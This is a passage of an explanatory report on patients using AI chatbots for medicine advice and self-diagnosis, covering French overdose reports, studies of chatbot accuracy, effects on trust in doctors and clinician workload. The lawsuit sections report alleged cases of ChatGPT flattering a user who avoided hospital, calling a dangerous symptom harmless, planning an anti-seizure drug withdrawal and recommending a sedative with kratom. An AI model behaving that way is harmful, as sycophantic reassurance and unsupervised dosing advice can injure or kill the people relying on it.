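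The eight patients were between 17 and 89 years old, and about half were 17 or 18. One needed hospital treatment. The reports included paracetamol overdoses and a pregnant woman who took too much of a migraine medicine on a chatbot's recommendation. Yaktu's *L’ANSM recense huit incidents liés à des conseils médicaux* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of French news coverage, adds that most of the reports involved dosing errors, some with antibiotics.

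In one of the eight cases, a patient received the wrong product because of a faulty automatic translation of a prescription, which is an AI error but not self-medication. Chauvin calls all eight cases serious, while What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) refers more neutrally to eight "incidents", one of which led to a hospital stay. The single hospital stay suggests that most of the patients did not become severely ill, though an overdose can be dangerous even if the patient recovers.

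A paracetamol overdose may cause no symptoms at first, which can make people wrongly believe they are safe, as ANSM's *Paracétamol* (2025) warns. Nausea, vomiting, stomach pain and heavy sweating may follow within 24 hours, and the drug can destroy the liver over the next few days. Someone who tells a chatbot that they took too many tablets but feel fine therefore needs urgent advice from a poison centre or a hospital. A calming reply could delay the antidote, which works best when doctors give it early.

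#### Why the real number is unknown

A case reaches the agency only if someone notices the harm and connects it to a medicine. The patient then has to mention the chatbot, or a clinician has to ask about it, and one of them has to file a report. A teenager who vomits for a day after taking too much paracetamol and never tells anyone won't appear in the count.

Chauvin reports that doctors who monitor drug safety fear the eight cases are only a small part of the total, and Jonniaux (2026), in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*, also suggests that the true figure could be much higher. How much higher is a guess, because eight reports would fit a total of about 160 cases if one in 20 reached the agency, or about 8,000 if one in 1,000 did.

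The chatbot may also not have caused some of the eight cases. People take too much paracetamol without asking anyone, and a person who consulted a chatbot first might have taken the same dose anyway. A report records only a suspected link, and the specialists who assess it often can't recover the conversation.

Later counts will be hard to compare with this one. The alert asks people to report such cases, so the number may rise next year simply because more clinicians ask about chatbots. Three months before the alert, doctors from drug-safety centres in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne published *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adverse reactions connected with AI. It may describe some of the same patients.

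Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, reports that calls to French poison centres rose by as much as 140% and attributes the rise to AI. Yophy (2026), in *Google et ChatGPT*, explains that people look something up for reassurance and come away more frightened by the AI's answer. A call counts even if the caller has only eaten a harmless berry, so the rise is better evidence of false alarms than of injuries.

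### What a chatbot doesn't know about the person asking

A safe dose depends on the person as well as the drug. The kidneys and liver clear most medicines from the body, so ordinary doses can build up to a dangerous level over several days in someone with failing kidneys. Weight matters most for children and very light adults. Some common painkillers, including ibuprofen, can harm the baby if taken late in pregnancy. A second medicine can slow the first one's removal or add to its effects, as when two sedatives together slow breathing.

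For these reasons, ANSM advises people not to self-medicate if they have kidney or liver disease, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or already take another medicine. It also warns that products with different brand names can contain the same active substance.

That warning points to a way two correct answers from a chatbot could add up to an overdose. Suppose someone with back pain asks for the maximum dose of Doliprane, a French brand of paracetamol, and the chatbot correctly gives the usual adult limit of 4 grams a day. Two days later the person has a cold and asks, in a new conversation, about Efferalgan. The limit is again 4 grams, because Efferalgan is also paracetamol. Someone who takes the maximum dose of both gets 8 grams a day. A pharmacist who sold both boxes would probably notice, but a chatbot would have to ask what else the person was taking.

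A user can tell a chatbot most of the facts about their weight, kidney function, liver disease and other drugs, and ChatGPT can now read some Americans' medical records if they connect them. Chauvin's claim that a machine is incapable of assessing these things is therefore too strong. But many people with reduced kidney function don't know they have it, the last blood test may be two years old, and a record rarely lists what someone bought at a supermarket. Users in the Oxford trial left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and people can just as easily fail to mention a forgotten herbal remedy or a possible pregnancy.

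The French health authority HAS (2026) tells the public that generative AI is a source of information and guidance, not a diagnostic tool or a prescriber. That distinction is hard to maintain in a conversation, because a chatbot can go from giving information about what a drug does to working out how many tablets a particular person should take tonight, which is a large part of a prescriber's job.

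### Tests of chatbots' answers about medicines

Most tests of how well chatbots answer questions about medicines have used models that are now old. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians on 70 real questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover between June and October 2023. Three evaluators, who didn't know which answers came from the chatbot, all rated the physicians' information as better and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers. Professionals tend to consult such a centre when the answer isn't in the leaflet, so their questions were probably harder than most patients' questions.

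Pariente, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Ask ChatGPT About Drug Safety?*, tested ChatGPT on questions that French drug-safety centres had received from patients and professionals. Experts judged 56.7% of its answers reliable, with a slightly higher share for patients' questions. This pilot study suggests that an early ChatGPT user who asked about a side effect had little better than an even chance of a reliable answer.

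Chatbots' performance on questions about medicines varies with the task. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a review, describes a test on cases involving 20 commonly prescribed drugs, in which GPT-4 was promising at spotting interactions and dosing errors but occasionally missed critical ones. According to another review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, ChatGPT did well on routine questions about how to use a medicine but much worse than pharmacists at recognising complicated adverse reactions. ChatGPT also gave ambiguous results when researchers asked whether a drug had caused a case of toxic epidermal necrolysis, the more extensive form of the reaction in the Delhi case.

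A chatbot that is good at routine questions but weaker at unusual reactions could help most people who ask about a medicine and still fail the few who are in danger. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models responded as if a drug's brand and generic names were two different medicines, which is another reason to worry about duplicate doses. Newer models may do much better on all of these tests. But the tests scored written answers, and none followed people to find out what they took.

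### Treatment delayed: Winters v. OpenAI

People can also harm themselves by not getting treatment. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026 over a blood clot that nearly killed him. The details come from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), and no court has tested them.

Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024. He had been ill since 2022, felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms, and was finally diagnosed with bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders became rarer as he used it more. By March 2025 it was giving him a schedule of morning, midday and evening doses for two supplements.

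In early June 2025 he had two sudden attacks of dizziness, the second while he was preaching. Emergency staff examined him after the second and told him his condition appeared stable. He went home and spent most of the following weeks in a recliner because he felt faint when he moved around.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control blood pressure, heart rate and other body functions. It said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it praised his decision as brave and "physiologically sound". It also advised him on when to take hydroxyzine, a sedating antihistamine, and approved of his combining two antidepressants. All three drugs need a prescription in the United States, so a clinician presumably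 prescribed any that he took.

On 13 July a patient asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with large clots in both lungs. One of his hospital doctors wrote that the patient did not have dysautonomia and had diagnosed himself from the internet.

The complaint quotes the conversations at length, which the bromide case report could not do, but Winters's lawyers chose the quotations. If the quotations are accurate and representative, they show a severe case of a chatbot agreeing with a user when it should have objected. It is harder to show that this caused the injury. According to the complaint, his doctors thought the clots had formed because he moved so little, but also that smaller, earlier clots might have caused the dizziness.

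If lack of movement caused the clots, the advice to stay in the recliner was harmful. If small clots were already making him dizzy in June, the main harm was the delay, because a scan could have found them before the large one. Both may be true, since weeks of sitting still would make further clots more likely. OpenAI could argue that the dizziness would have kept him in the chair anyway, and that the emergency staff hadn't sent him to hospital either.

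OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI in Health Care*, treats the lawsuit as an early warning to companies in a field without settled law.

### Treatment stopped: Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who lived in Seattle, died earlier in 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in California in late October. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) also reports the claim that the chatbot's advice was fatal.

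Parents suing OpenAI say their daughter reduced her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams a day to nothing with ChatGPT's help. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that no court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

The allegation is medically plausible. Stopping an anti-seizure drug suddenly can bring on seizures, so doctors normally reduce the dose over weeks or months. Even a gradual reduction can be dangerous for someone who still needs the drug, because the seizures may return without it. Before agreeing to a reduction, a neurologist would consider how long the patient had been free of seizures and what type of epilepsy they had. A patient who restarts lamotrigine after more than a few days without it has to build the dose up slowly again, because a high starting dose raises the risk of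 a severe rash, including Stevens-Johnson syndrome.

In court, it would matter whether Wan asked the chatbot if she should stop her medicine, or had already decided to stop and asked only how. It would also matter whether the chatbot told her to involve her neurologist, and whether a seizure killed her. The timing of her death alone can't establish the cause, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine as prescribed. If she had already decided to stop, a gradual schedule may have been safer than stopping overnight, though a reply that sent her to her neurologist would have been safer still.

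Another family sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. They allege that on the day of his overdose ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). The complaint refers to the effect he wanted from the drugs, so this case may be more about recreational use than treating an illness. OpenAI responded that Nelson had used an earlier version of the chatbot, that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to improve its responses to people in distress (Çıtak, 2026).

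### How many people act on the advice?

In the unrepresentative survey of 21 Arab countries by Abdelwahed and colleagues, about one in ten of all respondents had used a chatbot to look for information about taking medicines without consulting a physician. The question doesn't distinguish checking whether to take a tablet with food from choosing an antibiotic, and it doesn't show what respondents did next.

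In AXA Health's survey, AI users also commonly reported delays. Most delays do no harm, because most minor illnesses get better on their own. The survey didn't measure how many people became sicker while they waited.

Harm from antibiotics would be especially easy to miss. Someone who takes leftover amoxicillin for a cold will usually recover and may credit the drug. Unnecessary use also helps resistant bacteria spread, but the person who later gets an infection the drug can't cure may be a stranger, and no doctor would connect that infection to a chatbot.

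### What rate of harm does the evidence support?

These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because researchers don't know how many people were harmed or how many asked a chatbot about a medicine. Chauvin mentions the eight French reports alongside OpenAI's figure of 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, but dividing one by the other would be meaningless. The reports come from one country over about three years, while the users are worldwide and many never ask about a medicine.

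With an audience that large, harm could be rare for each user and still affect many people. If advice from ChatGPT seriously harmed one in 100,000 of those users in a given week, 3,000 people would be harmed, and most doctors would never knowingly meet one of them. I invented that rate, but the case reports, the French alert and the lawsuits can't show whether it is too high or too low.

Ordinary trials are too small to establish how often self-treatment on a tool's advice causes serious harm. If 3,000 people used a chatbot and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Participants in the Oxford trial were asked to imagine being ill, so they couldn't be harmed by a medicine.

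A better study would use health records to follow a very large number of people who ask chatbots about medicines, and compare their poisonings and emergency admissions with those of similar people who use a search engine or ask nobody. The comparison matters because people made dosing mistakes long before chatbots existed. The study would also capture benefits that reports of harm leave out, such as when someone asks about two cold remedies, learns that both contain paracetamol and takes only one.

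## How does a self-diagnosis affect trust between patient and doctor?

Most people in KFF's March poll who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. Many of them probably arrived with an idea of what was wrong. Their doctors had to both find the cause of the symptoms and address the explanation the patient already believed.

### How a consultation goes wrong

Some patients hide from their doctor that they have looked up their symptoms. If a doctor doesn't know that a patient with tingling fingers has been reading about multiple sclerosis, the doctor may correctly diagnose a trapped nerve but never explain why it isn't the disease the patient fears, so the patient goes home still afraid.

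Some patients shape their story to fit the disease they suspect. In *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first*, physician assistant Ben. K retells an ophthalmologist's anecdote about a patient who complained of a curtain cutting across their vision. This is the textbook description of a retinal detachment, which can blind an eye without prompt treatment. The examination found only a benign condition, and the patient then admitted to exaggerating some brief visual disturbances. ChatGPT had suggested a detachment, and the patient worried that the doctor would miss it without hearing the right words.

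This is a second-hand story about one unnamed doctor's patient, so it can't show how often people do this. The ophthalmologist could check by looking into the eye, but many doctors rely much more on what the patient tells them. Someone who reports a sudden, worst-ever headache will probably get a brain scan, even if they took the description from a chatbot.

A patient can mislead a doctor without meaning to. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, warn that a chatbot that helps someone prepare for an appointment also influences which symptoms they emphasise. If the chatbot suggests the wrong disease, the patient may leave out an important detail and lead the doctor towards the wrong diagnosis.

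A self-diagnosis can also strain trust when the doctor disagrees with it. A patient who has spent an evening with an agreeable chatbot may take "I don't think it's that" as proof that the doctor isn't listening. Some people trust the tool over the doctor, like the hospital patient's relative who relied on ChatGPT and wanted the staff to give more fluids. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists describe patients who asked for medicines a chatbot had recommended, or who compared a therapist's responses with the chatbot's.

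A doctor's reaction to a self-diagnosis can damage trust further. Farnood, Johnston and Mair (2020) found in *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* that some physicians took a patient's online research as a sign of distrust, and some feared looking incompetent or losing control of the consultation. One complained that "before starting you have to destroy" the patient's theory. A patient in the same review recalled mentioning the internet and watching the doctor lean back, sigh and seem to stop paying attention. A patient who already suspected that the doctor wasn't interested would take that as confirmation.

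### The evidence from before chatbots

Farnood and colleagues' review covers 25 studies published between 2007 and 2018, most of them based on interviews or focus groups. Most patients in these studies used both the internet and health professionals, and trusted the professionals more. When they brought up something they had read, they usually wanted to take part in decisions about their care, not to prove the doctor wrong.

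In one survey in the review, 81% of respondents had never shown their doctor what they found online, although 78% were interested in having a doctor recommend websites. Patients in other studies hesitated to raise their findings because they feared causing offence, felt embarrassed or thought there wasn't time. Those who did speak up often had a better reception than these fears suggest. In a survey of online support group users, 82% were satisfied with how their health professionals reacted to their use of the groups, and 16% reported negative reactions. But a disrespectful response could seriously damage the relationship, and some patients changed doctors because of one.

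Farnood and colleagues conclude that patients' online research can improve their relationship with their doctor. The evidence is weaker for patients who arrive convinced they have a particular disease, because few of the studies reviewed looked at self-diagnosis and most covered reading about health more generally. The review also left out mental health, where patients and doctors may find it harder to settle a disagreement.

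A survey of people who used the Isabel symptom checker provides evidence closer to self-diagnosis, since the tool lets people type their symptoms in everyday language. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2020) reports the responses of 329 American users, surveyed in March 2018. Of the 213 who saw a physician after using the tool, 103 discussed the results with the physician. Of those 103, 60% felt that the physician was open to the discussion and 20% felt that the physician was not. Only 41% thought the physician was interested in the results.

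The patients who said nothing worried that their doctors would disapprove or feel mistrusted. This makes the 60% hard to interpret, because if patients with unapproachable doctors kept quiet, the survey overstates how open doctors were. The silent patients may also have been wrong about their doctors, but they never found out.

Users who had previously received a wrong diagnosis or none at all were less likely to feel that the physician was interested in the tool's results (32%, compared with 59% of other users). Perhaps they had learned to expect indifference and perceived it even when the doctor was listening. They also had more long-term illnesses and more appointments, so they may have met more doctors who had nothing further to suggest. The comparison involves only 103 people, most of them from a group that was largely white, female and well educated.

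### Chatbot users in China

Ding and Wang have done the most detailed study of chatbots and trust in doctors. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they held 48 interviews, which also covered what happened at the doctor's. They based a questionnaire on themes from the interviews and used it to survey 546 AI users on an online panel over four days in January 2026. All of the people surveyed had also seen a health professional in the previous six months.

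The interviewees said that a chatbot helped them learn medical terms, decide what to ask and speak up during the appointment. One had a painful flare-up of gum disease at night and learned from a chatbot that irrigation, or rinsing out the infected area, might help. The next day a dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of this and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. Without the chatbot, the patient might not have known to ask for an alternative.

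Many interviewees concealed that their questions came from AI. One feared that the doctor would take it as a lack of trust and "treat me differently". Those who did tell their doctors generally said the doctors responded constructively and explained more fully. Ding and Wang infer that patients expect more resistance than doctors show. That may be right, but patients with friendly doctors are also more likely to mention a chatbot.

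Most interviewees said that AI had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged. Sometimes this was because the chatbot and the doctor agreed. The patient who had blamed a virus for stomach pain, for instance, trusted the doctor more after the chatbot and the doctor both pointed to recent meals. In other cases, a chatbot explained a diagnosis or prescription that the doctor had rushed through, and the patient stopped suspecting that the treatment was unnecessary.

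The survey results fit these accounts. On scales from 1 to 5, people who rated the quality of AI's explanations one point higher also rated their participation in appointments 0.62 points higher and their trust in doctors 0.48 points higher. In Ding and Wang's statistical model, how far the AI and the doctor agreed and how well the AI helped the patient understand the doctor's reasoning together accounted for about half of the association with trust. As sources of health information, doctors scored 3.8, chatbots 3.7 and search engines 3.3.

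We can't conclude from these numbers that using a chatbot makes people trust doctors more, because everyone in the survey used AI and there were no non-users to compare them with. Some people give high marks to everything on a questionnaire, and if many respondents did this, all six main measures would rise and fall together, as they did. Ding and Wang also didn't adjust for age, education or health, and the AI conversation and the doctor's visit could have concerned different illnesses.

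In the survey, people who rated AI more highly also tended to trust doctors more, which counts against the common fear that people who think highly of chatbots have turned against doctors.

### When the chatbot and the doctor disagree

Cao and colleagues followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they used both language models and doctors. The patients had conditions ranging from migraine to cancer, kept daily diaries and gave an interview at the end. Of their 587 diary entries about seeking advice, 478 (81%) involved only a chatbot, 80 involved both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician.

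When a chatbot's advice matched the doctor's, patients felt more confident and followed it. When the advice differed, they compared the two and sometimes challenged the doctor. One woman's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. She read in a chatbot's reply that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round and to ask for medication if the doctor wanted to continue. The doctor accepted this plan at a follow-up visit.

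Another woman resisted a doctor's urgent recommendation for surgery on her uterus because she wanted to discuss it with the chatbot and her family. Taking time to decide can be sensible, or dangerous if the operation can't wait. Cao and colleagues call this "fragile agency", meaning that patients feel able to question a doctor but may not know enough to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

The participants were mostly women in their twenties who already used chatbots, and 17 of the 42 people first recruited dropped out or wrote too little to include. The participants attended crowded hospitals where a consultation may last only a few minutes. A chatbot's long explanations may be less useful to someone whose family doctor has time to talk. The study didn't collect the doctors' views of these conversations.

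People recently diagnosed with cancer checked chatbots' answers against their physicians' explanations and trusted the chatbot less when the two conflicted, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*. The Korean psychiatrists had more mixed experiences. Patients sometimes trusted them more when a chatbot agreed with them, but in other cases chatbots undermined the psychiatrists' authority, the patient's adherence to treatment or the therapeutic relationship. The difference may arise because an oncologist can point to a scan or a biopsy, while a psychiatrist's diagnosis rests largely on conversation, which a chatbot can appear to offer too.

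### When the patient is right

One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had spreading pain, and a chatbot suggested shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and no breast disease was found. The patient trusted the first doctor less after this, but kept seeking medical care.

Ding and Wang treat this as an exception to the general pattern of stronger trust. A fall in trust isn't always harmful. If a doctor dismisses a reasonable suggestion that later proves correct, the patient has good reason to ask for a second opinion next time. In this case the first doctor may have been less mistaken than the patient thought, because shingles pain can begin days before the rash and checking for breast disease was a reasonable precaution.

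A patient in the diary study had learned the typical symptoms of a middle ear infection from a chatbot and suspected that she had one. When she described her symptoms, the doctor asked whether she was sure about the popping sound in her ear, then examined her again and confirmed the infection. Like the patient in the eye clinic, she had learned from a chatbot which symptoms to mention, but hers were real. A doctor who ignored anything that sounded rehearsed would have missed the infection.

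Chatbots have also sent people to doctors in time. Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026), an NPR story, describes Bethany Crystal, who asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs. It told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed an autoimmune disorder that lowers the number of platelets, which help blood to clot. Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent. No doctor had missed anything, so the case supports seeking care but not trusting a chatbot over a physician.

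In the same story, Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, says he often hears of chatbots spotting signs of a rare illness. Busy doctors look for common causes first, which is usually correct but fails the few patients who have something unusual. He is more likely to hear of such successes than of the many times a chatbot wrongly suggested a rare disease. Michigan Public also quotes Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, on a patient with treatable testicular cancer whom AI had advised to try ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug.

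People with rare diseases are among those most likely to know something their doctor doesn't, yet many don't tell their doctor what they learn from a chatbot. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* surveyed 115 patients and relatives and found that 78% had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Of the 23 who reported a professional's reaction, 14 said it was supportive and 9 said it was sceptical.

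### Patients and clinicians describe the same visits differently

Clinicians think they respond better than patients say they do. Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* presents the company's own survey of both groups. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, a medical reference service for clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in how clinics handle information from AI. The answer options for the two groups differed, but they can be roughly matched:

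| What the clinician did with the patient's AI information | According to patients | According to clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with it or reviewed it | 59% | 87% |
| Listened or acknowledged it, but went little further | 39% | 10% |
| Tried to redirect the conversation | – | 3% |

Clinicians may have described what they usually do, or believe they do, while patients remembered particular appointments. A doctor who nods, says "that's unlikely" and moves on may think they have dealt with the question, when the patient wanted to hear why. Responses also differed by age, with 86% of patients aged 30 to 34 feeling that clinicians took the information seriously, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 24.

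*Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment on patients' access to a chatbot, found a similar split. Among physicians whose patients had access, 36.7% described communication as very smooth, compared with 30.6% of other physicians. But patients with access rated communication worse and were less satisfied with the visit. One explanation is that chatbots raise patients' expectations. People have rated chatbots' written answers to health questions above physicians' for empathy and clarity, so a doctor's two-sentence explanation may disappoint a patient who has just read a chatbot's long one.

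Both results are tentative. The patients who answered the survey were a selected group, and the paper treats the physicians' answers as exploratory because few responded. *The double-edged sword of generative AI in dermatology*, a study of about 60 skin patients, found the opposite. Patients who had recently used AI were more satisfied with communication than those who hadn't, though both groups rated their doctors' empathy about the same. The patients had chosen for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

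Doctors have reasons to welcome a prepared patient. In the diary study, 18 of the 25 participants said that a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms accurately. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, told NPR that he no longer needs his oncologist to explain his scans, so the two of them spend appointments planning what to do next.

### Does self-diagnosis damage trust?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 47% said AI would make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% said it would make it better (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). The survey measured expectations rather than experience, and it covered AI in health care generally, including its use by doctors, so it is weak evidence about patients who consult a chatbot at home. Physicians are less sure. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*,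 25% agreed that generative AI could strengthen the relationship, 31% disagreed and 45% were neutral.

Studies of patients who brought a self-diagnosis to a doctor don't show that doing so generally damages trust. They don't establish a general benefit either, because the favourable results come mostly from people who like the tools. The best-supported view is that much depends on how the doctor responds. In both the older studies and the recent Chinese interviews, patients tended to describe a better relationship when doctors explained their reasoning and a worse one when doctors were dismissive.

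A serious weakness of this evidence is that it relies on patients' own accounts. Patients who already trust a doctor are more likely to remember a short answer as helpful, so their trust may affect how they judge the doctor's response as well as result from it. A stronger study would train a randomly chosen group of doctors to discuss patients' self-diagnoses openly, then compare their patients' trust with that of other doctors' patients.

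A doctor's response also can't explain distrust that existed before the appointment. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, included in Farnood and colleagues' review, 20% had gone online to diagnose themselves because they didn't trust what their health professionals had told them. The patient in the eye clinic was already afraid that the doctor would miss something. For patients like these, the self-diagnosis is partly a result of lost trust, and one good conversation may not be enough to restore it.

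## How much work does correcting patients' beliefs add for clinicians?

A self-diagnosis can lead a patient to book an appointment they would not otherwise have made, or it can lengthen one that would have happened anyway. An extra appointment takes much more of a clinician's time. If a visit takes 15 minutes and correcting a mistaken belief takes 3, one needless visit takes as long as five corrections. A chatbot that prevents a needless visit would save the same 15 minutes.

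### Do the tools bring in more patients?

In a survey of 300 British GPs, 88% agreed that data from the internet, apps and home devices would lead more of the "worried well" to seek appointments, and 76% had noticed more patients diagnosing themselves online in the past year, according to *Data explosion leading to more “worried well”* (2015) by MDDUS, which gives British doctors legal support. The survey was carried out for a debate funded by the drug company Astellas, according to domain-b's *UK doctors concerned internet health data swelling ranks of “worried well”* (2015). The first figure is a prediction, and the second doesn't show whether the self-diagnosing patients would have come anyway.

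Nuffield Trust's *The digital patient* (2019) warned that symptom checkers were risk-averse and might create unnecessary demand. It also found only weak evidence that online triage reduces demand. The warning about demand is reasonable because many tools still advise people with minor problems to see a doctor, but this adds work only if people follow the advice.

Radionova and colleagues reviewed the literature on how symptom checkers affect primary care in 2023. Some authors expected the software to take over routine questions and the triage of simple cases. Others expected it to add work through needless contacts, time spent explaining why the doctor disagreed with the checker, and the need to learn about the tools patients use. The reviewers also looked for effects on job satisfaction and stress, but no publication addressed them directly. None examined the work of practice assistants,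 who are often the first people a patient speaks to.

#### What people plan to do

The largest study of people's plans for seeking care suggests that a symptom checker could reduce demand. Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans*, analysed 158,083 sessions with Buoy, a free checker whose users report what care they intend to seek before and after getting its advice. In the roughly 91,000 sessions where users gave a definite answer both times, 32% switched to plans for less urgent care and 4% to more urgent care.

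The design probably exaggerates this shift. Buoy offered self-treatment and watchful waiting as answers only the second time it asked. Someone who planned to stay at home all along might therefore have chosen primary care at first and then appeared to change their mind. Only 12% of Buoy's sessions in the period included answers to both questions, and users who finish a questionnaire may differ from those who give up.

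A study of the Ada app in a British general practice found a smaller shift in the same direction, with 12.8% of patients planning less urgent care and 1.2% planning more urgent care. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, which describes both studies, notes that neither shows whether the advice was accurate or safe. If some of those patients needed the care they decided against, they may only have postponed their visits.

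People also don't always follow a tool's advice. In Meyer and colleagues' survey of Isabel users, 26 people reported getting advice from the checker to go to the emergency department, and 14 of them went.

#### What people say they did

In surveys, some chatbot users report seeing a doctor because of the tools' advice, and others report staying away. In a nationally representative survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, 14% of those who had recently used AI for health information said its advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The question was limited to providers they "otherwise would have seen", according to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*.

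Raynes and Maese estimate in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that about 14 million adults have skipped appointments because of AI. That looks too high, because they also report that a quarter of adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of that group is about 9 million. Either number would mean a lot of skipped appointments, but the article gives no matching figure for visits that people made only because of AI, so we can't tell from it whether total visits rose or fell.

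Two other surveys asked whether AI had led people to seek care or to delay it. In Saudi Arabia, 25.3% of respondents had sought care because an AI tool recommended it, and 22.3% had postponed a visit because one reassured them (*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, 519 of whom had used AI before a medical visit. Among those users, 35.5% said its influence was that they decided to contact a doctor sooner, 18.7% that they delayed the decision, and 14.3% that they decided not to go, while 31.6% reported no influence.

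The two directions nearly cancel out in both countries, as they did in AXA Health's British survey. But a visit booked sooner isn't necessarily an extra one, and a delayed visit may still happen. The Polish team recruited mainly through Instagram, and 84% of its respondents had used AI for health, so the sample is a poor guide to Poland as a whole.

*Supporting primary care through symptom checking artificial intelligence* (Mahlknecht, Engl and colleagues, 2023) reports the views of ten GPs in northern Italy whose patients had tried a symptom checker in the waiting room in autumn 2021. Seven thought it wouldn't help reduce unnecessary visits, and three thought it would. The patients had already come to the surgery, so the GPs couldn't see whether the checker would have kept anyone at home.

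The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether these tools increase or reduce the number of appointments. To find out, researchers would have to link people's use of a tool to their health records, as Winn and colleagues recommended in 2019, and compare their visits with those of similar people who didn't use it.

### When the clinic provides the symptom checker

Finnish health centres have used symptom checkers as an alternative to the telephone. A patient describes the problem online and submits a report, and a nurse usually reads it, decides what should happen next and contacts the patient. Kujala and Hörhammer (2022), in *Health Care Professionals’ Experiences of Web-Based Symptom Checkers for Triage*, surveyed 639 staff who worked with two such systems in 2020.

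Of these, 216 answered open questions about benefits and challenges, and three-quarters described both. The reports gave staff useful information in advance (75 mentions) and reduced phone calls (52), but only five comments mentioned fewer visits. Staff also had to call patients to clarify what they had written (56), found communication with them slow or cumbersome (74), and said the system created extra work or slowed them down (53). Some patients submitted a report, telephoned and turned up in person about the same problem.

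These staff were processing reports, not arguing with patients about a diagnosis, but the results show how a tool can shift work without removing it. Nurses may take fewer calls from patients but make more calls to them. Work could shift in a similar way when a patient pastes a chatbot's answer into a message to the clinic, and a study that timed only appointments would not count the time spent replying.

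### Extra minutes within the visit

The most widely quoted figures on correcting patients come from Zocdoc, an American appointment-booking company. Pearson (2026), in *More than 80% of clinicians have had to correct AI-supplied misinformation*, reports that Zocdoc hired the research firm Censuswide to survey 1,000 US healthcare providers and 1,186 patients in February 2026. Zocdoc charges providers, not patients, so it benefits if people who consult a chatbot then book a visit.

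In Zocdoc's own account, *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, 83% of providers said they had needed to correct information that a patient brought from AI. This shows that the experience is common among providers, but not how often each of them has it. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day for 200 days a year has 6,000 appointments. If one in 1,000 required a correction, the doctor would make six corrections a year and could truthfully answer yes, as could a doctor who made one every hour.

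Two of the survey's other results come closer to measuring workload. Sixty-three percent of providers said that patients who had used AI needed more visit time to deal with misinformation, and 60% said that patients' AI use can create more work overall. Neither figure measures how many minutes the work took or how many patients needed it.

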